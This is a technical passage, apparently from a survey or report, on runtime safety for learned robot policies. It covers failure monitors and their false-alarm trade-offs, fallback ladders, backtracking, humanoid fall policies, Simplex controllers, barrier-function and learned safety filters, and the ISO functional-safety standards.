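If failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when it catches most failures and seldom flags a successful run. Suppose that 2% of runs fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful runs. In 10,000 runs, 200 fail and the monitor catches 180 of them. It also raises an alarm in 490 of the 9,800 successful runs. Of the 670 alarms, 180 are real, or about 27%. If the false-alarm rate were 15%, about 11% of the alarms would be real.

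Whether that is acceptable depends on how long it takes to check an alarm. Suppose each failure would have stopped work for 120 seconds, and every real alarm prevents one. The monitor then saves 21,600 seconds in 10,000 runs, or 32 seconds for each of the 670 alarms. If a remote operator can look at the camera image and dismiss a false alarm in ten seconds, the monitor is worth having. If someone has to walk over to the robot for each alarm, the monitor wastes more time than it saves. If a missed failure could injure someone, however, it is reasonable to accept many false alarms.

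The same monitor becomes less useful as the policy improves. If training reduces the failure rate from 2% to 0.2%, only 18 of 517 alarms are real, about 3%, and the time an operator can spend on each falls to four seconds. An operator who finds nothing wrong 29 times out of 30 will probably stop looking carefully. For half of the alarms to be real at a 0.2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.2%, and setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires more than 500 successful runs. None of the monitors described here has been shown to reach such a rate on a real robot, and tests with a few dozen successful runs are too small to show it.

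A monitor can look accurate in retrospect and still raise too many false alarms while the robot is running. Suppose it checks the policy 300 times per run and wrongly raises an alarm at 1% of the checks in successful runs. It then averages three false alarms per successful run, yet the average score of each finished run might still separate successes from failures very well. Conformal calibration on the highest score of each run avoids this problem because it counts a successful run as a false alarm if even one check exceeds the threshold.

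Some alarms counted as false also detect real problems. These tests count any alarm in a successful run as an error, even if the robot had dropped the object and then picked it up again. An alarm at the drop would have been correct at that moment, though it would have interrupted a robot that could recover without help. Such alarms will become more common as policies get better at recovering, and operators may want the monitor to wait for a second drop.

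### Failures that leave no signal

Failures are hardest for a monitor to detect when the policy's plans and features look normal. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that simply stops and one that ignores the instruction. Their monitor can miss both because neither looks like confusion. Such failures are common on cheap arms like those Yu and Qiu tested, which often carried on as if a failed step had succeeded.

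A monitor that reads a policy's internal features can catch some of these cases. In examples from *SAFE*, two VLAs missed their grasp and still moved on to the placing step, and the failure score rose above the threshold. The features evidently reflected the empty gripper, although the policies did not act on it. But if an object looks to the VLA exactly like one it handles well, such as a sealed bottle in place of an open one, the features may contain no sign of the problem.

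Independent information is the best remedy. A vision-language model that compares the scene with the instruction can detect that the sponge is in the wrong pot. In the chair test, it caught nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms. It is weaker when the evidence is small or hidden. On precise assembly, even the best judge that Navasardyan and colleagues tested was not much better than chance. Simple sensors help in these cases. A gripper that closes to zero width is not holding a mug, and a scale under a packing box shows whether the item arrived. Such checks must be designed for each task, but they don't depend on how the policy interprets the situation, so they are less likely to fail when it does.

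### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm is timely if the robot can still prevent the damage, but it is often hard to tell from published detection times whether it could. The 9.6 seconds in Agia's chair test is measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how long before or after the mistake the alarm came. Agia states that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

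SAFE came closer to measuring lead time. People watched recordings of failed runs and marked the moment at which they would have taken over. With π0 and π0-FAST, the SAFE monitor often raised its alarm before that moment, at a false-alarm target of 15%. But when a robot froze or kept missing its grasp, the annotators were told to wait a few seconds or a few attempts before marking the failure, which gave the monitor extra time to raise its alarm first.

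On one benchmark, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then and could not yet have made a mistake, so the monitor was probably recognising tasks or starting positions in which the policy often fails. A warning this early is useful because the robot can still decline the job or ask someone to move the object before it touches anything.

Huang and colleagues also report alarms before the failure becomes visible. Their early scores show that the robot's movements give some warning in the first quarter of a run, but most failures would still go undetected at that stage unless the operator tolerated frequent false alarms.

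How early an alarm must come depends on what the robot does with it. Monitors of this kind update when the policy predicts a new chunk of actions, which may be every half second. In that time, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres. An update every half second is soon enough to stop a robot from carrying an empty gripper to the shelf, but not to keep it from hitting a hand that has just entered its path. A vision-language model that takes 14 seconds to answer can help only when the robot is stuck or has made a mistake that won't get worse in the meantime. If the alarm goes to a remote operator who needs 20 seconds to respond, it must come at least 20 seconds before the damage, or the robot must be able to wait safely where it is.

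## What should a robot do when it cannot carry on as normal?

When a robot can't carry on as normal, the right response depends on its body, its task and the ability it has just lost. A robot arm above an empty table can stop after an alarm and wait for help, but it can't safely wait for long if it is holding a pan of hot oil. A humanoid may fall if it stops in mid-stride.

A fallback is any behaviour a system switches to when normal operation is no longer justified. Graceful degradation is a fallback that keeps part of the work going. If even partial work is unsafe, the robot moves to its minimal risk condition, the safest stable state it can still reach. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, treats this state as dependent on the task and the robot's body. The robot may stand still, lean on a stable support, back away,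 set down a load or hand control to a person.

Before it gives up on a task, a robot can slow down, restrict its workspace, stop using a skill, try again, return to an earlier state or make a new plan. If none of these is enough, it can ask a person for help or stop.

### Doing less, within stated limits

A slower arm moves less between observations, so the policy can correct an error sooner. This helps when the objects stay still, but a robot packing boxes on a moving conveyor would miss them at half speed. Restricting the workspace keeps the arm out of areas the robot can no longer see or reach reliably. Dropping a skill removes only the work that depends on the lost ability.

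The survey recommends setting explicit limits for every degraded mode instead of treating it as normal operation with worse performance. Without them, the software that assigns tasks could still send the robot work it can no longer do. The table shows possible limits for the arm that unloads mugs.

| Loss | Still allowed | No longer allowed | Normal work resumes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| External camera | Picking from the rack at half speed, using the wrist camera | Reaching beyond the rack | The images are live and someone has checked the camera's position |
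| Grip-force sensor | Metal and plastic mugs | Glass and china | A technician has replaced and calibrated the sensor |
| Link to a remote computer | Setting down the mug and folding the arm | Any new task | The link has held for a minute and the policy has fresh images |

The one-minute condition stops the robot from switching back and forth when the connection is poor. Each row also needs its own tests. To show that half-speed picking with the wrist camera fails less than once in a hundred attempts, the developer needs 299 trials in that mode without a failure, however well the robot works with both cameras.

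### When a second try helps

One retry raises a 90% success rate to 99% if the two tries are independent, but it adds nothing if both fail for the same reason. Most jobs involve both kinds of failure. Suppose one mug in twenty is glass, the robot never manages to lift glass, and it randomly misses 5.3% of its grasps on other mugs. It lifts 90% of all mugs on the first try. One retry raises this to 94.7%, and a second raises it to just under the 95% ceiling. After one miss, the mug is glass about half the time. After two misses, it is glass 95% of the time, so a third try is almost certain to fail and may knock the mug over. The survey recommends limiting automatic attempts because contact, wear, delay and the burden on people accumulate.

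Retries work best when the cause of the failure was temporary. *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, a thesis, presents a monitor called Failure-Aware Recovery (FAR) that detects empty grasps and slips. FAR compares the policy's gripper command with the gripper motor's load and position. If they don't match, FAR discards the queued movements, makes a limited recovery movement and requests a new action chunk based on the current scene.

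In a test where scripted human interference forced empty grasps, FAR raised success from 32% to 100% for π0.5 and from 40% to 82% for SmolVLA. These conditions favour a retry, because the interference caused the miss and the policy could often do the task when it tried again. FAR also improved success on most groups of LIBERO tasks and on a real arm. It needs no extra sensors or retraining, but it detects only failures that affect the grip.

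### Stepping back and planning again

A policy that has moved the arm into an unfamiliar position may do better if the arm returns to an earlier one. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) presents a way to do this without changing the VLA. Like the monitor in *SAFE*, a small network uses the VLA's internal features to estimate the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path and returns control to the policy.

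The controller reverses the movements the arm actually made, which can differ from the commanded ones, for example if the table blocked the arm. It also reverses the gripper's commands, so retreating past a grasp reopens the gripper. The main tests allowed three retreats per run.

The table gives the results on LIBERO-Long, the group of long simulated tasks, with 2,500 runs per policy in each condition.

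| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Both conditions had the same time limit, twice the usual one, and retreats counted towards it. The gains therefore don't come from extra time, which by itself had added only 2.3 to 3.7 points. However, Landeg and Tambe chose the settings partly using the same runs. On runs they hadn't used to choose the settings, the gain for π0.5 was 0.7 points instead of 1.6, while the gains for the other two policies held up.

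SmolVLA succeeds in 61% of runs, so if these retries were independent fresh attempts, retrying after every failure would rescue 61% of the failed runs. Backtrack rescued a net 19%. This may be partly because Backtrack returns only the arm to an earlier position. A mug that has rolled away stays where it is, and the retreat can push objects further out of place. The robot also has less time left, and some false alarms interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

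Landeg and Tambe express the cost of false alarms with a simple formula. Let F be the share of runs that would fail without help and S the share that would succeed. If the method rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, then

change in success rate = c·F − b·S

On one group of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time, so successes outnumbered failures 124 to 1. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would have lowered the overall success rate even if every original failure had been rescued. Across the short tasks, Backtrack's effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1, depending on the policy and the group of tasks.

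Poor settings can also make a policy worse on long tasks. With a threshold of 0.90, π0.5's success rate fell by 1.9 points with retreats of up to 150 steps, but rose by 0.8 points with retreats of 50 steps. Allowing five retreats instead of one made no clear difference, as one would expect if retreating doesn't remove the causes of most of the remaining failures. All of these tests were in simulation.

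Some failures require a different movement rather than a return to an earlier position. *FailSafe* (2025) generates failures in a simulator and pairs them with recovery actions that the robot can execute. Training on these pairs can teach a robot, for example, to turn a fallen mug upright.

Other failures need a new plan. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics* combines a vision-language model with a behaviour tree, a structure of conditions and actions that the robot keeps rechecking as it works. The system looks for likely failures before the robot acts and, during the task, adds any condition the plan left out. For example, a drawer must be open before the robot can put a mug in it. When no existing skill fits, the system can generate a new one. The researchers tested it on a real YuMi, an ABB industrial robot.

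### A ladder of fallbacks

A robot also needs a fixed order in which to try these responses. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a four-step ladder. In their system, a policy suggests several action chunks, a learned model ranks them by likely progress and risk, and a fixed safety check rejects any that break the robot's limits. If the check rejects them all, the robot goes down the ladder:

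1. Stop, using a braking movement that engineers have checked beforehand.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent state in which at least one movement was allowed.
3. Replan, by generating more varied suggestions over a shorter period and checking them again.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take control and saving the recording for later training.

Here the robot stops first because that gives it time to work through the other steps. It starts this sequence only when every suggested movement breaks a limit. An arm that carries an empty gripper to the shelf breaks no limit, so the robot still needs a failure monitor.

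Zhong and colleagues, who work for a Chinese robotics company, tested their system only in simulation. The table gives the share of 600 runs in which each outcome occurred.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Robot stuck | Human intervention | Ladder used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Policy and safety check | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Policy, safety check and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

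The difference in collision rate between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the robot without the ranking got stuck almost twice as often. A robot that never moved would have no collisions, so developers need to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the robot avoids collisions while working or by stopping often.

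Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting a rate for each step of the ladder but publish only the combined one. The separate rates matter because a robot that backs up briefly in 8% of runs is much more useful than one that calls a person in 8% of runs. The combined rate also leaves out some of the human help. People intervened in 12% of runs, but the robot used the ladder in only 8%, so at least a third of the runs with an intervention did not involve the ladder.

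### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The ladder assumes that the robot can stop safely from any state it is allowed to enter. That is reasonable for an arm that is bolted to the floor, has brakes on its joints and holds nothing dangerous. But a vacuum gripper drops its load when the pump loses power, and a robot that is helping someone out of a chair has to keep supporting them or lower them gently.

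A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If it loses motor power it collapses, and if it locks its joints while off balance it topples rigidly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, simulated falls of the Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid 1.3 metres tall. Going limp produced the hardest impacts of the strategies they compared, with peaks above 400 newtons.

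A robot can learn to fall more softly. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a falling policy for a 16-kilogram two-legged robot at Disney Research. The reward function penalised hard contacts, weighting the head four times as heavily as the legs, and rewarded the robot for ending in a pose the user had chosen. A suitable final pose makes it easier to stand up again. In simulation, the policy produced smaller impacts than switching the motors off, loosening the joints or locking them.

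Adjusting the weights can also protect a particular part of the robot. When Strauch and colleagues increased the weight assigned to a simulated battery pack on the robot's back, the median force on the pack dropped from 36 newtons to zero. The force exceeded in only 5% of falls dropped from 3,322 to 811 newtons. However, the robot ended slightly further from the chosen pose.

They then pushed the real robot over with a stick, using ten different final poses, and found no noticeable damage. Ten falls are too few to rule out damage in nearly one fall in three. The robot also relied partly on a motion-capture system that tracked its body from outside, and a customer's site would not normally have one.

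The policy doesn't determine when the robot should fall, so a working robot would need a separate trigger. Triggering too early makes the robot fall deliberately when it could have kept its balance, while triggering too late leaves no time to soften the impact.

Xu and colleagues trained one policy, FIRM, to regain balance, soften a fall and stand up, so the robot doesn't need a separate decision between balancing and falling. They started from five recordings of people falling and getting up, then used reinforcement learning to adapt the movements to the robot. In one demonstration, a real G1 robot regained its balance after its motors lost power for half a second. A robot doing other work would still need a rule for handing control from its task policy to FIRM.

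The next table compares how often the G1 stood up after a fall. HoST is an earlier learned method, and the manufacturer's routine follows a fixed sequence of joint movements.

| Surface | Manufacturer's routine | HoST | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, flat | – | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Simulated, uneven | – | 23.2% | 93.2% |
| Simulated, wavy | – | 10.2% | 55.9% |
| Real, flat mat | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
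| Real, slippery plastic | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

HoST almost always stood up on flat ground in simulation, but only once in ten tries with a real robot on a mat, so the simulated results are a poor guide to how often a real robot will get up. On the real robot, any advantage FIRM had over the manufacturer's routine could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues argue that the routine can't adapt to varied fallen positions, but these counts don't test that claim. Heavy loads also remain a problem, as FIRM's success rate in simulation fell from 75.6% with an extra 10 kilograms to 21.2% with 20.

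Both teams measured forces on the robot, not on anyone nearby. A soft fall by a 35-kilogram machine can still injure a child or spill whatever the robot is carrying. If the robot has enough warning, it is safer for it to put down its load and sit or kneel while it can still control its movements.

### Losing a joint, a camera or the link

Developers can prepare a policy for a broken joint by having the simulator lock or weaken a randomly chosen joint in each training run. The policy also receives recent commands and joint positions, so it can identify the joint that is not responding. FIRM's training includes a brief version of this, with the motors off for 0.04 to 1 second. That prepares the robot for a short power cut but not for walking on a knee that stays locked.

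Training can't overcome every mechanical limit. A gripper's position and orientation take six numbers to describe, so an arm with seven joints can lose one and still reach many of its usual poses. If an arm with six joints loses one, it can no longer reach some combinations of position and orientation. It may still lower a box straight down but be unable to tilt a jug to pour, so its degraded mode should exclude pouring.

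A developer can prepare a policy for a missing camera by blacking out one camera's images in some of the training examples, so that the policy learns to use the others. Without this training, a policy may still succeed some of the time, as three models did when Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera in simulation. That is too unreliable for the robot to carry on as normal, although it might be able to put down what it is holding.

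A camera that freezes is more dangerous than one that goes black, because the last image still looks plausible. The robot therefore needs to check the age of every image. Gradual faults, such as a camera mount that slowly works loose, are harder to detect, and the survey recommends that the robot act cautiously when its sensors disagree instead of routinely averaging their readings.

Robots that depend on a remote computer also need a plan for losing the connection. The thesis on remote deployment describes problems that occur even before the link fails completely, including chunks of instructions that arrive too late, pauses between chunks, and scenes that have changed since the policy received its images. If a chunk contains one second of movement, the robot has at most one second of instructions left when the link breaks. Balance, braking and support for a load must therefore run on the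 robot itself. A smaller on-board policy can finish a simple movement or set down the object, but it should not accept every job the larger policy could do.

Zhong and colleagues' system can run its ranking model on a nearby computer, which cuts the typical decision time from 590 to 165 milliseconds. In 0.4% of decisions, or about once every 40 seconds if the robot makes them back to back, the answer took longer than 300 milliseconds and the robot continued without it. The policy and the safety check stay on the robot, so during a long outage it would run without ranking. In simulation, the success rate was 55% without ranking and 62% with it, which gives the operator an estimate of how well the robot would perform in an outage.

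A rarely used fallback can easily go untested. Suppose a robot loses its link once every 100 hours and the on-board policy mishandles one loss in 20. A single robot would then have one bad outcome every 2,000 hours, but a fleet of 100 would have one every 20 hours. Operators can find such faults earlier by deliberately cutting the link while the robots do harmless work.

### Asking a person

People react too slowly to prevent most falls and collisions, so the robot has to handle those itself. People are more useful when an instruction is ambiguous, when the robot needs permission, or when it has to choose between ways to recover. Before asking for help, the robot should reach a state in which it can wait.

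An operator who takes over needs time to understand the situation. The survey recommends that a request for help include the robot's current state, the task, the hazard, what the robot can no longer do, the available choices and the time left to respond. Answering "Which of these two mugs?" takes much less time than steering the arm through a video feed from an unfamiliar kitchen. The system should also record when control changes hands and confirm that the person has accepted it. Otherwise, the robot and the operator may each wait for the other to act.

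Operators' response times depend on their workload. Someone who has watched a quiet screen for two hours may miss the first request, and someone who has just helped one robot has to understand a new scene before helping another. The survey therefore recommends measuring takeover times under realistic workloads and network conditions. A test in which the operator is already watching the right robot will underestimate takeover time.

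Suppose one operator looks after 20 robots, each robot asks for help four times an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds on average. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing model predicts that a robot waits about a minute on average before the operator starts on its request. But a shared cause can make many robots ask at once, as happened to Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout. If all 20 ask together, the last one waits nine and a half minutes. Starting on every request within a minute would then take seven operators, although one is enough on an ordinary day.

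An operator can shorten the queue of robots waiting for help by first helping those that are holding loads or standing near people, and by answering a question once for all the robots that share it. Each robot's waiting state must still be safe for the longest plausible wait, not just the average one. A humanoid that has to balance while it waits should sit down before requesting help.

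## What protects people when the learned policy is wrong?

Because remote operators react too slowly, protection against injury has to run on the robot itself, and it can't depend on the policy, which may be what has gone wrong. The usual solution is a simple safeguard between the policy and the motors. An engineer can fully check a rule such as "brake if anything comes within a metre", provided that the distance sensor and the brakes work as specified, but nobody can check what a network with billions of parameters will do in every situation.

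The distance in such a rule comes from the physics of stopping. If v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking deceleration, then

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.56 metres while braking, or 0.86 metres in total. Halving the speed cuts the total to 0.29 metres.

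The robot must also allow for people's movement while it stops. Stopping takes 0.95 seconds, and someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume, covers 1.52 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking 2.4 metres from the person, plus an allowance for sensor error and outstretched arms.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

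The Simplex architecture applies this idea to more complicated machines. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them during operation. A high-performance controller, here the learned policy, performs the task but has no safety guarantee. A second, simpler controller does less, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module checks the policy's commands and switches to the simpler controller when necessary.

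The trusted controller can recover the machine only from certain states, which form its region of attraction. The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while the machine is still inside that region. In the braking example, the trusted controller is the brake, and the region contains every state in which the obstacle is further away than the stopping distance. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.15 metres between checks, so the module has to switch when the obstacle is 1.01 metres away instead of 0.86.

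For most machines, nobody can calculate the exact region. Engineers use a smaller one that they can prove is safe, so the module often takes over when the policy could safely have continued. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces these unnecessary takeovers by calculating regions in advance for several trusted controllers and for different conditions. The decision module then combines the regions that apply at the moment. In tests that included a physical mobile robot, the system stayed safe under injected faults and shielded a policy trained by behaviour cloning. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

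That robot only had to follow a path, so two numbers, its sideways offset and heading error, described its state. The state of an arm reaching into a pile of mugs can't be described so compactly.

Later versions of Simplex relax parts of the original design. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out that the trusted controller in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can hand control back and retrain the policy. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup controller's commands during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. But Jäger and colleagues warn that run-time proofs may not finish before the deadline on a small onboard computer.

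Blending the two controllers' commands would avoid an abrupt switch but can be dangerous. If the policy steers left around a post and the trusted controller steers right, the averaged command sends the robot straight into the post.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function lets a safeguard make smaller corrections. It is a function B of the robot's state that is positive while the robot can still avoid the hazard. In the discrete-time form used by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, every command has to satisfy

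B(next state) ≥ α · B(current state)

where α is a constant of at least 0 and less than 1. In words, one step may use up only a fixed share of the remaining safety margin, so a positive margin never becomes negative. The filter picks the permitted command that is closest to the policy's own.

For the braking robot, B can be the distance to a wall minus the stopping distance. Distance alone would not work, because a robot 10 centimetres from the wall at full speed is certain to hit it. At a constant 1.5 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 0.15 metres in each 0.1-second step. With α at 0.9, a step may use up at most a tenth of the margin, so the robot can stay at full speed until it is 2.36 metres from the wall and then has to slow down gradually. With α at 0.5, it can stay at full speed until 1.16 metres and then has to brake harder.

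The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists, and it is difficult to construct a suitable B for a robot with many joints and limited motor power. Jäger and colleagues add that the filter may have to solve a hard optimisation problem at every step, and that near the boundary it can switch on and off rapidly, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors.

The guarantee also depends on knowing where the hazard is, because the inequality applies to the software's model of the hazard, which may not match the real object. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) covered the gripper, wrist and forearm of a real SO-101 arm with five virtual ellipsoids and kept them away from a sixth around the hazard. A depth camera located the hazard at the start, and the software then tracked its movement in the images. The arm touched the hazard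 in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from 7% to 43%.

A filter can also act while the policy is generating its movements. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier constraint into that process. It reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on the SafeLIBERO benchmark, better than correcting one action at a time. A collision rate of about 17% would still be far too high if the obstacle were a person.

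### Hazards that distance cannot express

Some harm has nothing to do with distance. An arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end spills them without hitting anything, and no engineer can easily write an equation for how sweets move inside a soft bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned a safety filter for this case. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of an arm handling a bag of Skittles, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a classifier learned to give those situations a negative score, ℓ. A second network then learned a value V that satisfies

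V(now) = the smaller of ℓ(now) and the best V(next) that any action can reach

V is the lowest score the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible. A negative V means a spill is unavoidable, even if nothing has fallen out yet. The filter uses the world model to predict the result of each proposed action, and a safety policy takes over when V gets too low.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested the filter on a policy they had deliberately trained on bad grasps. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy, and it also worked with Skittles bags of other colours. But when the arm replayed a dangerous movement with M&M's bags, which are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds.

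A learned filter can therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, just like the policy it guards. The theory behind V would guarantee safety if the world model, the classifier and the value were all exact. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that each of these can be wrong, so their implementation has no formal guarantee. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, likewise describes such filters as useful empirical safeguards without strict guarantees. Nakamura's team also tested a learned filter in a simpler simulation of a car avoiding an obstacle, where they could calculate exactly which starting states a perfect controller could keep safe. The learned filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 such states.

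Recognising danger is easier than choosing a safer action. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) had a policy propose 16 action chunks at a time in simulation and trained networks to predict which would break limits on contact force, tilt and the movement of other objects. The networks identified dangerous situations well, with a ROC-AUC of up to 86%, but a network that wasn't given the proposed action scored just as high, so the score mostly reflected how dangerous the situation was. When the networks ranked the 16 proposals within one situation, they scored 55% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Bolla, an independent researcher, trained the networks on only one policy's data, and more varied data might improve the ranking.

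Zhong and colleagues keep the fixed safety check separate from the learned ranking. One reason to do this is that if the ranking only included a large penalty for predicted collisions, a badly mistaken prediction could still put a dangerous movement first. Their check tests speed, stability, stopping distance and forbidden areas, takes 14 milliseconds and doesn't change when developers retrain the model. It covers only hazards that its sensors and model include. Zhong and colleagues say it would miss a transparent obstacle, for example, or a person who steps in after the check.

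*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter to accept constraints stated in ordinary language. Developers would not have to train a new filter for each hazard, but the filter may fail in a new way, by misinterpreting a constraint.

### What safeguards cost in finished tasks

Developers have to weigh a safeguard's benefit against the work it prevents. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. It also recommends separating safe failures from unsafe ones and counting unnecessary interruptions.

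Bolla's results show why a success rate alone can mislead. On LIBERO's long tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 88% of runs, but only 70.5% of runs were free of violations, so in at least 17.5% of runs the robot finished the task but broke a limit. Bolla added a filter that tried out each proposed movement in an exact copy of the simulation. The share of runs without violations rose to 94%, and success fell to 83%. The share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose by 19.5 points, so the filter mainly removed successes that had involved a violation.

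No real robot has an exact copy of the world to test its movements in. When Bolla gave the filter object positions that were typically wrong by about 3 millimetres, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on one group of tasks and 34% on the long ones. Checking the alternatives also took 5 to 8 seconds, but the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second. In more than 40% of the decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of the 64 proposals was safe, so even a perfect filter needs a fallback movement, such as lifting the gripper.

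How the safeguard intervenes also affects whether the robot completes its task. When a filter simply switched to the safety policy, the arm did not spill the open bag but often failed to lift it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues replaced the switch with a learned barrier function. They trained it to give scores that change smoothly instead of jumping at the moment of failure, and included movements from the task policy so that it could score those too. Safe completion on the real arm rose from 38% to 80% because the function guided the arm to a better grasp instead of blocking the bad one.

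A filter that is set too strictly can stop almost all work. In a simulated test, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tightened the risk threshold of an older kind of learned filter from 0.1 to 0.05. Violations fell from 28% of runs to 22%, but the share of runs that were harmless but unfinished rose from 4% to 70%.

A safeguard can also increase success when collisions are causing the failures. *VLSA* (2025) reports that a barrier filter called AEGIS improved both safety and task completion in cluttered scenes. Zhong and colleagues found that a basic collision check reduced collisions from 18% to 11% of runs but barely changed success, which went from 54% to 53%. Their full check, which also tests whether the robot could still stop, prevented more collisions at about the same success rate.

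None of these tests includes people walking past. If someone comes within 2.4 metres of a robot 30 times an hour and the robot waits ten seconds each time, it loses five minutes of each hour, or 8% of its working time. A fence or a lower speed may reduce its output less.

### How often may the safeguard itself fail?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective functions work when needed. One such function is stopping a robot arm when a person crosses a light curtain. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 (2023) grades the control parts that carry out these functions by their average rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave people unprotected.

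| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

The required level depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. Engineers then calculate the failure rate from data on the individual parts, any duplicate channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. They must also rule out design errors and shared causes that would disable both channels at once.

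These rates describe the safety function, not the policy. Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours, behind a protective stop that fails once in a million hours. If nobody notices the failure, the next dangerous command goes through about 100 hours later, so there is about one unprotected command per million hours. A policy that issued dangerous commands a tenth as often would barely change that figure. The rates also don't measure how well the robot does its task, so a robot that drops every mug it picks up can still have a level d protective stop.

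These numbers are also why engineers hesitate to give a learned policy the protective role. To show by testing alone that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, they would have to run it for about three million hours without such a failure, which would take one robot 340 years. A relay has few ways to fail, and decades of records for similar parts help engineers predict them, but a neural network has neither advantage.

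ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete application, including its tools and surroundings. The 2011 edition generally required safety functions to meet performance level d and keep working after any single fault. The 2025 edition spells out the requirements for individual safety functions and sorts robots into classes, with less strict requirements for small, weak and slow ones. It also incorporates earlier guidance on keeping a protective distance between robots and people who share a space, and on limiting the force of contact. It adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. A manufacturer can meet these requirements without showing that the policy is good at its task.

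Cutting the power, the classic emergency stop, suits balancing robots badly because it can make them fall. ISO 25785-1 is meant to set requirements for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, including legged ones. It is still a draft, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a humanoid against it. For now, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the robot's work area.

### Arguing that learned behaviour is safe

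A performance level doesn't help if the safety function has the wrong specification. A scanner can work perfectly and still fail to detect a glass door. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the system's design or perception is inadequate for the situation. Developers following it are meant to find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from the known ones, and look for others. A learned policy that misses every glass mug has the same kind of weakness.

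A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), sets out what that argument has to cover for autonomous products, with a focus on driverless vehicles. The developer has to support every claim, including claims about machine learning, have the case assessed independently, and check in operation whether its assumptions still hold, but the standard doesn't prescribe a fixed list of tests. Developers can apply the same reasoning to kitchen robots, although neither standard was written for them.

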